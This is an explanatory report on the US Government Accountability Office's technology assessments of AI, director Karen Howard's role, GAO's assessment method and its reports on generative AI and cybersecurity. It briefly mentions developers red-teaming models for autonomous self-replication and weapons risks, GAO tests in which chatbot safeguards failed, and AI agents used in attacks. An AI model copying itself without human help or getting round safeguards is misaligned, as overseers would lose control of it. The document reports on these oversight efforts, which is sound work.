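# Karen Howard and GAO's technology assessments of AI for Congress

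## What are GAO's technology assessments, and what is Karen Howard's part in them?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the audit, evaluation and investigative arm of the United States Congress. It is best known for audits, in which it checks how federal agencies spend money and run programmes, then tells named agencies what to change. Since 2002 it has also produced technology assessments, which are balanced analyses of a technology's effects on society, the environment and the economy, including indirect or delayed effects. Several recent assessments cover artificial intelligence (AI), and the latest, from November 2026, is on AI and cybersecurity. Karen Howard, an environmental chemist by training, is one of the GAO directors responsible for this work.

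GAO keeps the assessments separate from its audits, which examine whether agencies are doing their jobs. GAO (2019) described the assessments as a product line, independent of oversight, that explains a technology's policy implications and its potential effects on government and society. They also examine what the technology can do and what stands in its way. Assessments now usually end with policy options, which are actions that policymakers could consider and that GAO lists without endorsing. Much of the newer AI work concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or other content when prompted.

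### How the work begins

A GAO project can begin with a request from a committee or member of Congress, a legal mandate, or a decision by the Comptroller General, who heads the agency and can start work on his or her own authority. Requests and mandates account for at least 95 percent of GAO's resources, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Orice Williams Brown's 2026 testimony as Acting Comptroller General. Mandates are GAO's highest priority and typically make up about half of its ongoing work.

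Technology assessments depart from this pattern more than audits do. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), an account of its scientific work for Congress, explains that the agency often begins assessments on its own initiative to anticipate what several committees will need. GAO addressed a 2023 assessment of fusion energy to four committees and eight other members who had expressed interest, and a 2021 assessment of quantum computing and communications to four committees and four members. Other assessments do follow a request, including the 2022 one on machine learning in medical diagnostics. Starting work unasked suits a subject like AI, which falls to many committees and may change faster than they can request assessments. It also gives GAO's managers considerable influence over which technologies Congress hears about.

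### From OTA to a GAO team

Congress had an agency for this purpose before GAO took it up. By a 1972 law it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and in 1995 it stopped paying for it. (GAO dates the cut to fiscal year 1996, which began in October 1995.)

In 2002 Congress directed GAO to pilot technology assessment. The first study, on biometrics for border security, came out that November. Studies of cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, wildland fires and cargo containers followed by early 2006. The appropriations committees then asked GAO to make the work permanent, and the appropriations act for fiscal 2008 let it use up to $2.5 million of the money it already received for salaries and expenses on assessment studies. The permanent function was slow to produce assessments, and the list GAO drew up in 2019 has none between January 2006 and July 2010. AI first appears in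 that list in March 2018, with a report based on a forum of experts from industry, government, universities and nonprofit organisations.

A larger change followed in January 2019, when GAO created the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA), merging its technology assessors with the staff who evaluated federal science programmes. Congressional negotiators had encouraged GAO to set up a new science and technology office in the conference report on the 2019 legislative branch budget. In the plan it sent to Congress that April, GAO promised to designate staff whose main job was to write assessments and give technical help, to develop methods and standards separate from its audit rules, and to add policy options to its assessments. In December 2019 it published a handbook on designing assessments, with Howard as one of the two contacts.

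STAA grew quickly. It began with 49 people and, according to GAO (2022), had 116 in 2021. GAO projected 175 for 2025, including more than 40 with doctorates. That projection is the newest figure for the team, and it may now be too high because GAO as a whole is shrinking. Brown told the Senate that GAO's 2027 request would support 3,210 full-time posts, about a tenth fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024, even with a 5.9 percent rise in appropriations.

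GAO sorts its science publications into four types:

- technology assessments, the in-depth studies;
- Science & Tech Spotlights, two-page explainers that typically take three months;
- "On the Horizon" trend papers, which look further ahead and began in November 2024;
- audits of federal agencies, which can carry recommendations.

Between 2019 and February 2025, STAA issued 67 audit reports, 53 Spotlights and 32 assessments. Much of its help to Congress is never published. Its staff gave more than 90 technical consultations in 2024, and over 2023 and 2024 they and other GAO experts advised on 17 pieces of draft AI legislation. In April 2026, Brown gave the Senate a list of 44 assessments since 2019, including those then under way. Eight of the 44 have AI in the title.

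### Howard's career

Howard taught high school chemistry and biology for 12 years before joining GAO in September 2007. According to the biography printed with her GovLoop essay, *The Double-Edged Sword of Emerging Technology*, she has bachelor's degrees in biology and secondary education from Penn State, master's degrees in analytical chemistry and in education, and a doctorate in environmental chemistry from the State University of New York.

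Howard first worked on GAO's Health Care team, where she led reviews of federal drug pricing and of how the Food and Drug Administration approves products. In 2014 she moved to the Center for Science, Technology, and Engineering, which wrote GAO's technology assessments before STAA existed, and two years later she became an assistant director. She helped develop STAA in 2019 and was a director there by December of that year. GAO lists her in that post, alongside chief scientist Timothy Persons, on the draft *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2019). She is the only STAA contact listed on the revised *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021). She works from GAO's field office in Huntsville, Alabama.

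In January 2023 Persons left for the consulting firm PwC, and Howard became acting chief scientist while GAO ran a nationwide search for a successor. The chief scientist advises teams across the agency on technical subjects from nuclear engineering to data analytics. FedScoop's *GAO names Karen Howard as acting chief scientist* is the fullest press account of the appointment. The earlier work it describes was at GAO, as both Howard's biography and Rascon's *GAO Appoints Karen Howard Acting Chief Scientist* make clear, but the FedScoop article twice misprints GAO as "GSA", the abbreviation of the General Services Administration, which could suggest that she had worked there instead. Rascon credits her with more than 15 years at GAO. Her acting term ended within the year, and GAO (2023) introduced Sterling Thomas as its new chief scientist in a December 2023 podcast. GAO's publications have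 since listed Howard as a director.

### The AI work that carries her name

GAO publishes its reports under its own name and lists one or more directors as contacts. A contact is responsible for the report and takes questions about it. Readers cannot tell from the listing who wrote which part or who chose the policy options.

Howard is a contact on at least three GAO publications about AI. The earliest is *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2022), the assessment of machine learning in medical diagnostics. GAO prepared it with the National Academy of Medicine, and Howard signed the foreword to the joint publication. She is the sole contact on GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) on the malicious use of generative AI, issued that December. She shares the role with Kevin Walsh and Jennifer Franks on *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the November assessment. Walsh belongs to GAO's Information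 Technology and Cybersecurity team, so this assessment drew on specialists from outside STAA.

The handbook is a guide for everyone at GAO who designs a technology assessment, including AI assessments led by other directors. If Howard has influenced what Congress reads about AI beyond those three publications, it is most likely through this handbook, although many people contributed to it. GAO drew on its teams' experience, outside experts and public comments.

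### Who else does the work

John Neumann, not Howard, heads STAA in GAO's July organisation chart (GAO, 2026), which lists Thomas as chief scientist. Persons was previously both chief scientist and one of STAA's two managing directors, according to his speaker biography at AGA, a professional association for government finance staff. He joined GAO in July 2008, the year it hired its first chief scientist.

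Below that level, several directors divide the subjects between them, and more than one handles work on AI. Candice Wright oversees work on federally funded research, intellectual property and the commercialisation of new technology, according to AGA's *Candice Wright*. She and Walsh are contacts for the July 2025 review in which GAO (2025) counted federal agencies' uses of generative AI. She and William Russell are contacts for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), about how agencies buy AI. Both are audits of government practice. Brian Bothwell's areas in GAO's *Find an Expert* directory include technology assessment, cost estimating and technology readiness, meaning how close a technology is to working in the field. Sarah Harvey, Director of Science and Technology Assessment, is the contact for a 2026 Spotlight on AI tools that write up and code medical visits.

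Different people can be responsible for GAO's reports on the same subject. In medical AI, Howard was responsible for the 2022 diagnostics assessment and Harvey for the 2026 Spotlight on medical records. "GAO's work on AI" shouldn't be credited to any one of these people. The contact line on each report shows who is responsible for it.

### What Howard has said in public

Howard explains most clearly why the work matters in the GovLoop essay, which she wrote while acting chief scientist. She argues that nearly every technical advance brings both opportunities and problems, and that society too often waits and then has to react to consequences that were "unintended — but not unforeseeable". She thinks it is more effective to analyze a technology before it is adopted. But elected officials are rarely scientists and do not have time to become experts in every field they deal with, so they need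 an impartial team to do the analysis for them.

Howard is arguing here for technology assessment in general. AI appears only in her opening list of exciting technologies, next to ocean energy and better batteries, and the examples she develops are brain-computer interfaces and carbon dioxide capture. She doesn't give a case in which Congress acted on an assessment, which a sceptic would want to see. The 2022 foreword is narrower still. It thanks the experts who took part and explains that GAO and the academy brought them together to hear a range of perspectives.

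Neither text contains a personal position on AI risk, and Howard appears not to have given one in any interview, podcast or testimony. Colleagues have done most of GAO's public speaking about AI. Her colleague Persons discussed it on GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) podcast. Taka Ariga, GAO's chief data scientist, testified to a House committee in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), as did Carol Harris, a director working on information technology, in *Veterans Affairs* (2025).

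STAA's staff had spoken at more than 420 outside events by September 2022, and according to an older version of GAO's expert directory, its experts "often speak publicly about our work". They probably have to keep to that work. A director can explain what GAO found, how it gathered the evidence, and the advantages and drawbacks of each policy option. But it would be awkward for someone whose office promises Congress unbiased and balanced findings to personally predict whether AI will cause a catastrophe, or to support a particular AI bill. Howard may well hold firm opinions about AI, but the published opinions are GAO's rather than her own.

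## How does GAO carry out an assessment, and why does it give options instead of recommendations?

GAO describes its method in the 2021 edition of the *Technology Assessment Design Handbook*, which Persons and Howard signed. That edition appears to be the latest. GAO told Congress in March 2025 that its teams were using it, and GAO's web page for the handbook had no notice of a replacement in late 2025.

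To write the handbook, GAO staff reviewed 20 GAO technology assessments and 12 other GAO reports that had analysed policy options. GAO also received public comments over about a year, including some from former OTA officials. The staff found that assessments have no uniform design, so the handbook is mostly guidance that teams adapt to their subject. Teams must still follow GAO's agency-wide rules on evidence and quality, which apply to assessments as they do to audits.

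### From a request to a published report

GAO divides the design of an assessment into three stages, though teams often go back to an earlier stage when they learn something new.

A GAO team first settles the scope of the assessment. It starts from the congressional request, if there is one, and makes a "situation analysis", a first look at the technology and its social, legal and economic setting. This usually involves a preliminary literature search, a few early interviews and a check of what GAO has already published. The team then decides which types of the technology to cover, in which sectors and over what period. By the end of this stage, it has research questions, a list of people to consult and, if it plans to offer policy options, a draft policy objective. It should also record what it has left out, because the scope limits the conclusions it can later draw.

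Next the team plans how to answer the questions. It chooses methods and data sources, looks for gaps in the data, picks outside experts and drafts a first list of possible options. It also produces a design matrix, which lists the information needed for each research question, its source, the method and the limitations, and a project plan with tasks, dates and staff. Senior managers must approve the approach before the team continues.

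In the last stage, implementation, the team gathers and analyses the evidence, revises the plan if necessary, agrees with colleagues across GAO on what the evidence supports, and then writes a draft. An independent analyst checks the source of each piece of information in the draft, and lawyers and specialists in research methods review it. Federal agencies and outside experts comment on the draft before GAO publishes the report.

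### Experts and evidence

Outside experts matter more in an assessment than in an ordinary audit. They help a team understand the subject at the start, supply evidence in the middle and review the draft at the end. Since 2001 GAO has had a standing contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which help it find suitable experts and convene meetings of specialists from government, industry, universities and other bodies.

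When the same experts advise a team and then review its draft, they are well placed to catch mistakes in how it reports their views, but they are less likely to notice a point of view that was missing from the meeting. Some teams have guarded against this. According to GAO, the team for the 2018 report on AI sent its draft to members of the expert meeting and to two additional experts.

The handbook has an appendix on the strengths and limits of different kinds of evidence:

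- **Testimony.** Open-ended interviews are quick to set up and good for finding out how and why something happens. They are slow to analyse, and a few extreme answers can skew a small sample. Surveys can measure how common a view is, but they take longer to prepare, are hard to change once they have gone out and lose value if few people reply.
- **Documents.** A systematic review of the literature lets several staff collect information in the same way, and its results may apply widely. It takes a lot of labour, and context gets lost when staff reduce long texts to categories. Administrative records are less prone than interviews to people's biases about themselves, but a team has to check that they are reliable.
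- **Direct observation.** A site visit quickly gives vivid examples. It is hard to know how typical they are.

More structured ways of collecting information generally make answers easier to compare and count but give less context, so GAO's teams combine methods. For the 2020 assessment of 5G wireless networks, the team interviewed officials, companies and researchers, held an expert meeting, and analysed responses to a questionnaire it had sent to 146 stakeholders.

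### How a team builds policy options

Policy options begin with a policy objective, which states the overall aim. GAO requires the objective to be balanced so that it does not bias the assessment for or against any course of action. A team offers policy options only if it has set an objective.

In an overview of STAA's work, GAO says it develops options for "actual or hypothesized" congressional policy goals. GAO therefore sometimes has to suppose what Congress might want, and that choice affects the rest of the assessment.

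Once the team has an objective, it collects possible actions from the literature and from experts, groups similar ones and drops those outside the scope. To analyse the rest, it chooses the dimensions that suit its subject from those GAO suggests: relevance to the objective, effects on the people concerned, cost and feasibility, legal implications, size of effect, ease of implementation, timing, uncertainty and the potential for unintended consequences.

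The published report lists each option's "opportunities" (possible benefits) and "considerations" (drawbacks or obstacles). Teams may not present a single overall ranking. GAO also says that its lists may be incomplete and that policymakers can choose something else.

### An example: AI in patient care

By February 2021 GAO had published four assessments with policy options: one on irrigation, one on 5G and two on AI in health care. The first AI assessment, published in December 2019, covered machine learning in drug development. The second, published jointly with the National Academy of Medicine in November 2020, covered AI tools that help doctors, nurses and hospitals look after patients. Howard was the contact for the second, so her named work on AI predates the 2022 diagnostics assessment.

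Four members of Congress asked for the patient-care assessment. GAO limited it to tools used where health care providers work. The academy covered AI in homes and other settings in a separate paper, for which it was solely responsible. GAO's policy objective was to find options that could help maximise the benefits of these tools and mitigate the challenges. The team based this objective on the requesters' interest in American competitiveness and in using AI to improve care. The objective is neutral about which action to take, but it is based on the assumption that hospitals will and should use AI. If the team had been asked whether some of these tools belonged in hospitals at all, it would have needed a different objective.

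The team ran four literature searches, one of them for policy ideas. It interviewed federal agencies, industry and professional organisations, a private firm, academic researchers, a health care system and a consumer group. It did not test any of the tools itself. GAO acknowledged that the sample was small and that the interviews could not represent everyone involved.

GAO then held an online meeting of 18 experts over two days in spring 2020. Most were from universities and hospitals, and a few were from companies. None was listed as representing a patients' organisation. Two of the six sessions were about policy. GAO had checked the experts for conflicts of interest and found that one had a stake in a company developing AI for patient care. It kept that expert on the panel because the discussion would not focus on any particular product, and it did not interview the company or mention it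 in the report.

From all this the team drew up a list of 107 policy ideas, including doing nothing new. It removed those outside the scope or unlikely to achieve the objective, and grouped the rest by theme. It merged duplicates, folded narrow ideas into broader ones and treated some as examples of how to carry out an option, leaving six options. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other federal health agencies reviewed the draft, as did the Department of Veterans Affairs and 14 of the 18 experts.

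The table shortens GAO's own summary of the six.

| Option | Possible benefits | Possible drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage developers and health care providers to collaborate | Tools that fit more easily into daily work | Tools may suit only one hospital; providers may lack time |
| Develop or expand access to high-quality data | Easier development and testing; less bias | Greater privacy and security risks; costly coordination |
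| Encourage best practices, such as standards | Guidance on using tools, formatting data and reducing bias | Agreement takes time; some practices won't suit every institution |
| Create chances to learn skills across disciplines | Providers use the tools more effectively | Medical training may take longer |
| Clarify oversight | Tools are more likely to stay safe and effective after deployment | Coordination is difficult; excess regulation could slow innovation |
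| Keep the status quo | Current efforts may solve the problems | Problems may remain or get worse |

In the full report, GAO supports several of the drawbacks with evidence from earlier audits. To show that sharing data can be difficult, for example, it cites the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, which abandoned a plan for a joint health record system after the office in charge reported spending about $564 million on it. Standards can take from 18 months to a decade to develop. GAO can draw on this experience because it also audits federal programmes.

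GAO did not assess how well the options would work or take a view on how far the law would have to change, although the handbook lists size of effect and legal implications as suggested dimensions. Its account of the method also doesn't list the ideas it rejected or how many it rejected at each step, so readers can follow the rules the team used to get from 107 ideas to six but cannot check how the team applied them.

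### How a recommendation differs

GAO addresses a recommendation to a named official, who is supposed to carry it out. In October 2026 GAO reported on "Responsible AI" in the Defense Department, the department's approach to making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. A Senate committee had called for the review in a report. By February 2026 the department had counted 378 uses of AI, and a strategy issued that January emphasized speed.

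The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer has the main responsibility for developing and deploying AI across the department and for overseeing Responsible AI. GAO found that this office had trouble with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the officer define roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule for the forum where the department's different parts discuss Responsible AI, and that the officer address the shortage of suitable staff.

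GAO also asked Congress to consider directing the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI issues, which were still outstanding. GAO's formal term for a suggestion like this is a "matter for congressional consideration".

Each patient-care option begins with what "policymakers could" do, and GAO uses that word to include Congress, federal agencies, state and local governments, universities and industry. In the Defense Department, GAO could compare an office's work with its assigned duties, but no single office is responsible for making AI work well in American hospitals. Much of what the options call for would fall to private companies and hospitals, which do not answer to GAO. This is probably part of why assessments don't end in recommendations.

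### What GAO does afterwards

GAO tracks each recommendation until staff close it as implemented or not implemented, according to its *Reports & Testimonies* page in 2016. STAA made 210 recommendations in its audits between 2019 and February 2025. According to GAO, agencies agreed with 194 of them and had implemented 94.

GAO also reports on which matters for Congress are still open. In a 2026 report, it estimated that acting on 13 of them could be worth $1 billion or more each.

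GAO doesn't seem to track policy options the way it tracks recommendations. In its 2025 account to Congress, it gave a count of recommendations adopted but not of options. The follow-up procedure in GAO's handbook covers the status of recommendations and any financial or other benefits of GAO's work, so staff could record a benefit that came from an option, but they don't have to find out what became of each option. GAO also surveys congressional staff on whether its publications are useful, clear and timely, but a good score doesn't show that anyone acted on them.

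Tracking options would be harder than tracking recommendations. Nobody has to reply to an option, and thousands of hospitals could adopt one without telling GAO. Congress could also appear to have chosen the status quo option when it had never read the report. GAO could still check, a few years after an assessment, whether Congress or the main federal agencies had taken up any of the options.

### Should GAO rank its options?

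When it planned STAA in 2019, GAO said that policy options would give Congress "a broader base of information for decision-making". The handbook adds that different options serve different goals, and that policymakers can choose among them according to the trade-offs and their own goals. To rank wider data sharing above or below the status quo, GAO would have to decide how much loss of privacy is worth accepting for better medical software. This is a political judgement, and elected members have a better claim to make it than GAO's staff.

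An unranked list can also serve readers with different needs. A hospital could start working with developers without waiting for Congress, and a state government could use the material on training. GAO also works for both parties. When a Senate committee recommended a permanent assessment function at GAO for fiscal 2008, it cited the agency's record of objective, balanced and nonpartisan reports. Taking sides on a contested technology could damage that record and, in turn, the audits that make up most of GAO's work.

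The drawbacks are serious, though. A member of Congress with time for one bill on medical AI gets no help from the 2020 assessment in deciding which problem to take on first. No official has to answer for any of the six options, and ignoring them costs nothing. Recommendations at least get a response, even if agencies often fail to act on them. (The 94 implemented out of 210 may understate how well recommendations work, because about a third of the audit reports dated from fiscal 2024 and agencies had had little time.)

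Even an unranked list reflects many judgements by the team, which words the objective and decides which ideas are unlikely to achieve it. In the patient-care assessment, all five options for new action were mild. Policymakers could encourage, develop, create or clarify, but none of the options was a specific new requirement or restriction. The experts may have proposed nothing stronger, or the team may have merged stronger ideas into broader ones; the published account does not show which.

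The argument about trade-offs also depends on how much analysis a team does. In the patient-care assessment, GAO says that wider access to data could reduce bias but could also increase privacy risks. It doesn't say how large either effect might be, which makes the trade-off hard to weigh. Other teams have measured more. According to GAO, the team for the 2019 irrigation assessment modelled water use in an illustrative watershed and ran a statistical analysis of federal data on crops and technology.

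GAO could do more to compare options without endorsing any of them. The handbook rules out only a single overall ranking, so a team can estimate which option would cost least, which would work soonest and which has the strongest evidence. Members of Congress would still have to decide which of these mattered most.

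## What have the assessments told Congress about AI?

GAO's *Technology Assessment* (2018), its first on AI, reported on a two-day forum in July 2017. According to GAO, 21 experts discussed cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services. They wanted policymakers to encourage data sharing, improve safety and security, update regulation and work out how much risk is acceptable.

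GAO's later work on generative AI goes much further, and most of it answers a single letter.

### The senators' request

In June 2023 two Democratic senators, Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Gary Peters of Michigan, asked GAO to assess the harms of generative AI and how to reduce them. Peters then chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Markey and Peters (2023) asked 13 questions. Some were technical, such as how to protect training data from tampering. Others were about commercial pressure to cut safety testing short, the workers who label data and remove disturbing material, the environment, and the government's use of AI. The last was about risks from more powerful AI, "up to human extinction".

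About a week later, GAO agreed to assess generative AI, according to FedScoop's *Congressional watchdog agrees to take on generative AI assessment*. GAO divided the work into four reports.

| Subject | Published | Type | Policy options | Contacts | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial applications | June 2024 | Technology assessment | None | Bothwell, Walsh | 12 months |
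| Training, development and deployment | October 2024 | Technology assessment | None | Bothwell, Walsh | 16 months |
| Environmental and human effects | April 2025 | Technology assessment | Six | Bothwell, Walsh | 22 months |
| Use by federal agencies | July 2025 | Audit | None | Wright, Walsh | 25 months |

Howard is not a contact on any of them. GAO now lists Bothwell as a former director.

GAO's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (June 2024) is a short primer in question-and-answer form. It explains that generative AI creates new content, whereas older AI mostly classifies things or makes predictions. Generative AI also needs far more data, and it is usually harder to tell why it produced a particular output. GAO told Congress that training one large model can take tens of thousands of processors several months and cost several hundred million dollars. It also warned that large models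 may have abilities that could not have been predicted from smaller ones, though it noted that some experts attribute this to how researchers measure performance. GAO took the possible uses in schools, hospitals and businesses from published literature and did not check whether the technology could do what the literature described.

The October 2024 report covers how companies build and test their models. GAO interviewed the same eight developers for both reports: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. All had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. GAO found that they commonly run benchmark tests, have teams from several disciplines review models before release, and monitor how people use them afterwards. They also do "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Several developers told GAO that this includes tests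 for autonomous replication, meaning a model copying itself without human help, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Neither 2024 report answers the senators' questions about commercial pressure, the theft of models or the treatment of data workers. The tests for autonomous replication and weapons risks come closest to addressing their question about extinction. Markey and Peters had offered to adjust the study with GAO's staff, so they may have agreed to drop some of their questions.

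### What the developers did not disclose

Most of what GAO learned about safety practices came from the companies that use them. The companies told GAO little about their training data beyond what they had already published, and many said only that it was publicly available information from the internet. They regarded the details as proprietary. They also did not explain how they select and filter data to comply with their own privacy and safety policies. GAO wrote that without this information "we cannot evaluate the efficacy of those processes". One expert told GAO that transparency about training data had worsened over time.

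GAO did not evaluate the other practices either, including red teaming, although companies were willing to describe them. Congress therefore learned which precautions developers say they take, but not how well the precautions work. GAO mentions a company research paper in which a newer model caught a type of attack that an older one had missed. But the company chose that example, and it doesn't show how often the newer model fails.

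GAO had better access when it studied the government. For the July 2025 audit, GAO reviewed the lists of AI uses that agencies must file, picked out the uses that seemed to involve generative AI, and asked the agencies to correct its analysis. All but the Department of Veterans Affairs did so in time. Across 11 agencies, generative AI uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, and 61 percent of the 2024 uses supported internal work such as writing and finding information. Officials at 10 of 12 agencies said that existing federal policy, such as on privacy, could make it harder to adopt generative AI. GAO made no new recommendations in this audit.

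Private developers don't answer to GAO in the same way, but GAO can test their products from outside. In a separate 2026 investigation, GAO covertly tested four commercial chatbots and found that their safeguards could fail. Such tests provide useful evidence about finished products, but Congress cannot learn from them what data a company used or how it decided a model was safe to release.

### Energy, water and five risks to people

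The April 2025 assessment has the same problem with missing data. GAO began it in November 2023, according to a listing by EPTA, a European network of bodies that assess technology for parliaments. 404 Media's *Even the U.S. Government Says AI Requires Massive Amounts of Water* quotes GAO's account of its methods. The team talked to officials, companies and researchers, convened a group of experts, went to AI conferences and read what agencies and others had written. The result is closer to a review of other people's estimates than to the meta-analysis 404 Media calls it.

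GAO found that generative AI uses a lot of energy and water, and that companies generally do not report how much. Its main figures, which date from April 2025 or earlier, were:

- **Electricity.** Data centres accounted for about 4 percent of US electricity demand in 2022, and the International Energy Agency expected 6 percent in 2026. These figures cover all data centres. GAO could not tell how much of the demand came from generative AI.
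- **New data centres.** Many need 100 to 1,000 megawatts, roughly the demand of 80,000 to 800,000 households. Cooling can take up to 40 percent of a data centre's energy.
- **Training.** Estimated carbon emissions were 552 metric tons for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 8,930 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Emissions also depend on location. They are lower in the Northwest, where 44 percent of electricity comes from hydropower, than in the Midwest, where 38 percent comes from coal.
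- **Use.** At 250 million queries a day, generative AI would use as much electricity as 26,071 US households and 1,100,836 gallons of water. That is about a tablespoon of water per query.

Some of these numbers are far less exact than they look. GAO warned that estimates of generative AI's effects are "highly variable because of a lack of available data". The training figures are also for models that companies have since replaced, so a member of Congress who quoted them today could be badly wrong about current systems.

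GAO described five risks that AI poses to people: unsafe systems, lack of data privacy, cybersecurity concerns, unintentional bias and lack of accountability. An unsafe system might, for example, give false information or help someone do harm. Part of the problem, according to GAO, is that even designers do not fully understand how these systems produce their outputs, which makes it hard to foresee dangers or decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. GAO said it was difficult to make definitive statements about the risks because the technology changes quickly and developers keep some key technical information private.

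The five include neither extinction, the subject of the senators' last question, nor job losses, although GAO gave job losses as a reason for the study. According to *GAO Issues Report on Generative AI’s Environmental and Human Effects* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, GAO discussed labour markets separately, along with public services, education, and research and development.

### The options of April 2025

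GAO gave policymakers three options for environmental effects: keep the status quo, improve data collection and reporting, or encourage innovation. It gave another three for human effects: keep the status quo, encourage the use of AI frameworks, or share best practices and establish standards. The frameworks are voluntary guides to managing the risks of AI, and one of GAO's two examples was its own AI Accountability Framework.

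The option "Improve data collection and reporting" deals most directly with the gaps GAO had found. GAO said policymakers could encourage industry to share information on the environmental effects of making and disposing of equipment. Developers could also publish details of their models and the infrastructure they use, including figures for energy, carbon emissions and water. GAO said this would allow policymakers to identify specific environmental effects to address.

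GAO listed two drawbacks. Companies may not want to release information they consider proprietary. And once generative AI is built into ordinary products, its energy and water use may be hard to separate from that of other software.

The first drawback is serious because the option relies on encouragement. The companies had already declined to give GAO details of their training data, and it is not obvious that encouragement would make them more forthcoming about energy. A legal duty to report would address this more directly, but GAO did not list one among its example approaches. Better reporting could also help the option on innovation, since GAO noted that technical work to reduce environmental effects may need better data from industry. A reader could reasonably conclude that improving reporting should come first.

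GAO's table of options doesn't estimate what any option would cost or how much difference it would make. For the option of maintaining the status quo on the environment, GAO says only that innovation may address some challenges without extra resources and that current efforts may not be enough.

### How the press and Senator Markey read it

Some coverage made GAO sound more decided than it was. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, wrote that GAO's "recommendations for policymakers" included better data collection and wider use of AI frameworks, then added that policymakers could also choose to do nothing. GAO did not classify any of these as recommendations, and doing nothing was one of the options it listed. Akin more accurately described the measures as policy options and listed the status quo first in each group.

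Senator Markey welcomed the assessment six days after its release, saying in a statement that it "confirms what we have known to be true", namely that AI has real costs for the climate and communities (Senator Markey's office, 2025). GAO found that generative AI uses significant resources, but it also wrote that the technology's benefits and risks, including its environmental effects, were "unknown or unclear", so the assessment did not confirm how large the costs are.

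Markey also urged colleagues to pass his Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for measuring AI's environmental impacts and create a voluntary system for developers to report them. It closely resembles GAO's option on data collection, but Markey and three other members had introduced it in February 2024, more than a year before GAO published the option, so he was using the assessment to support an existing bill.

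### AI and cybersecurity in 2026

GAO published its assessment of AI and cybersecurity on 20 November 2026. For it, GAO reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed people in agencies, universities and industry, and held a meeting over several days with experts from all three.

GAO found that AI helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers use it to work faster, reach more targets and write more convincing fraudulent messages, and some now use AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. Defenders use AI to analyse network traffic, find flaws in software and sort through large amounts of information. GAO also found that generative AI introduces new weaknesses into the systems that defenders protect. Defenders also face high costs and a shortage of skills, and several experts complained of fragmented regulation and too little data sharing.

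In one of GAO's two examples of recent attacks, a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services against devices with weak passwords. Older security measures would have helped, and one of GAO's options is to apply basic practices better.

GAO grouped its 16 options under four policy goals, which it drew from experts, executive orders, national strategies, federal laws and its own list of high-risk government programmes.

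| Policy goal | Options |
|---|---|
| Address gaps in guidance and practices | Harmonise cybersecurity requirements; share threat information better; close gaps in AI-related privacy risks; apply basic security practices better |
| Address research gaps | Expand research on safe adoption; improve identity management for AI agents; expand AI testing environments |
| Govern AI tools throughout their use | Set up a predictable fallback for critical functions; require human authorization for consequential actions; buy AI products according to risk; validate outputs before and during use; check whether tools are worth having; create a senior privacy role; restrict autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions pending certification |
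| Enhance the workforce | Maintain current cybersecurity skills; strengthen AI expertise |

None of the 16 options is to keep the status quo, though policymakers can still do nothing, since GAO calls the options a "menu of alternatives". In April 2025, GAO had listed inaction as an option with its own advantages and drawbacks, which made it easier to compare with the rest. Leaving it out makes some kind of action look like the natural choice.

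Several of the options are also stronger than anything in the 2025 assessment, where the main verbs were "improve", "encourage" and "share". The human authorization option would require a person's approval before an AI security tool takes an action with serious consequences. The restriction pending certification would keep autonomous and "nondeterministic" AI out of important functions until it had passed some form of approval. Nondeterministic AI, which includes generative AI, can produce different outputs from the same input.

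Both options have drawbacks. If AI lets attackers move faster, a defender who has to wait for a person to approve each important step may respond too late. Certifying a tool is hard without agreement on what it should be able to do, and GAO found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating generative AI's offensive or defensive capabilities. Unless the research and testing options came first, a restriction "pending certification" could last for years.

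The stronger wording doesn't necessarily mean stronger law, because GAO counts industry and standards bodies as policymakers. A company could require human authorization in its own security team without any action by Congress. The wording is probably stronger partly because the subject is narrower. It is easier to propose a firm rule for AI tools that defend computer networks than for generative AI's effects on society. Even so, these options give a legislator something much closer to a rule than "encourage innovation" does.

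### Timing and use

EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment* gives May 2026 as the start date for this project. If that is right, GAO finished in about six months, compared with 17 months for the assessment of environmental and human effects. GAO addressed the report to Congress but named no requester in its summary, so it is unclear whether anyone requested the report or, if so, how long they waited for it.

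GAO's reports on AI can quickly become outdated when federal policy changes. In the October 2024 report, GAO relied partly on a 2023 executive order to decide which safety practices counted as common. A new president revoked that order three months after the report came out. The White House budget office also replaced its main guidance on federal AI use in April 2025, while GAO was still auditing federal agencies, but GAO was able to include the new guidance before it published the audit in July.

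In June 2018 Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, testified about that year's AI assessment to two subcommittees of the House science committee, one on research and technology and the other on energy, according to infoDOCKET's *Research/Reference* (2018). This is the oldest and clearest documented use of an AI assessment. It shows that members heard the findings, but GAO was presenting its own work, and the testimony is not evidence that members acted on it.

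Members of Congress and federal agencies have also referred to other GAO publications on AI. Markey and Peters cited GAO's Spotlight on generative AI in their 2023 letter, nine days after it came out. The Department of Energy and the Office of Personnel Management told GAO they had used its AI Accountability Framework to guide their own policies. Neither is a technology assessment, but both are easy to use because the Spotlight is very short and the framework describes good practice for agencies.

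No bill, law or agency action appears to have adopted an option from the April 2025 assessment. Markey's statement comes closest to a legislative use, but his bill predates the assessment. The cybersecurity assessment is too recent to have had much effect.

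## Has GAO filled the place of the Office of Technology Assessment?

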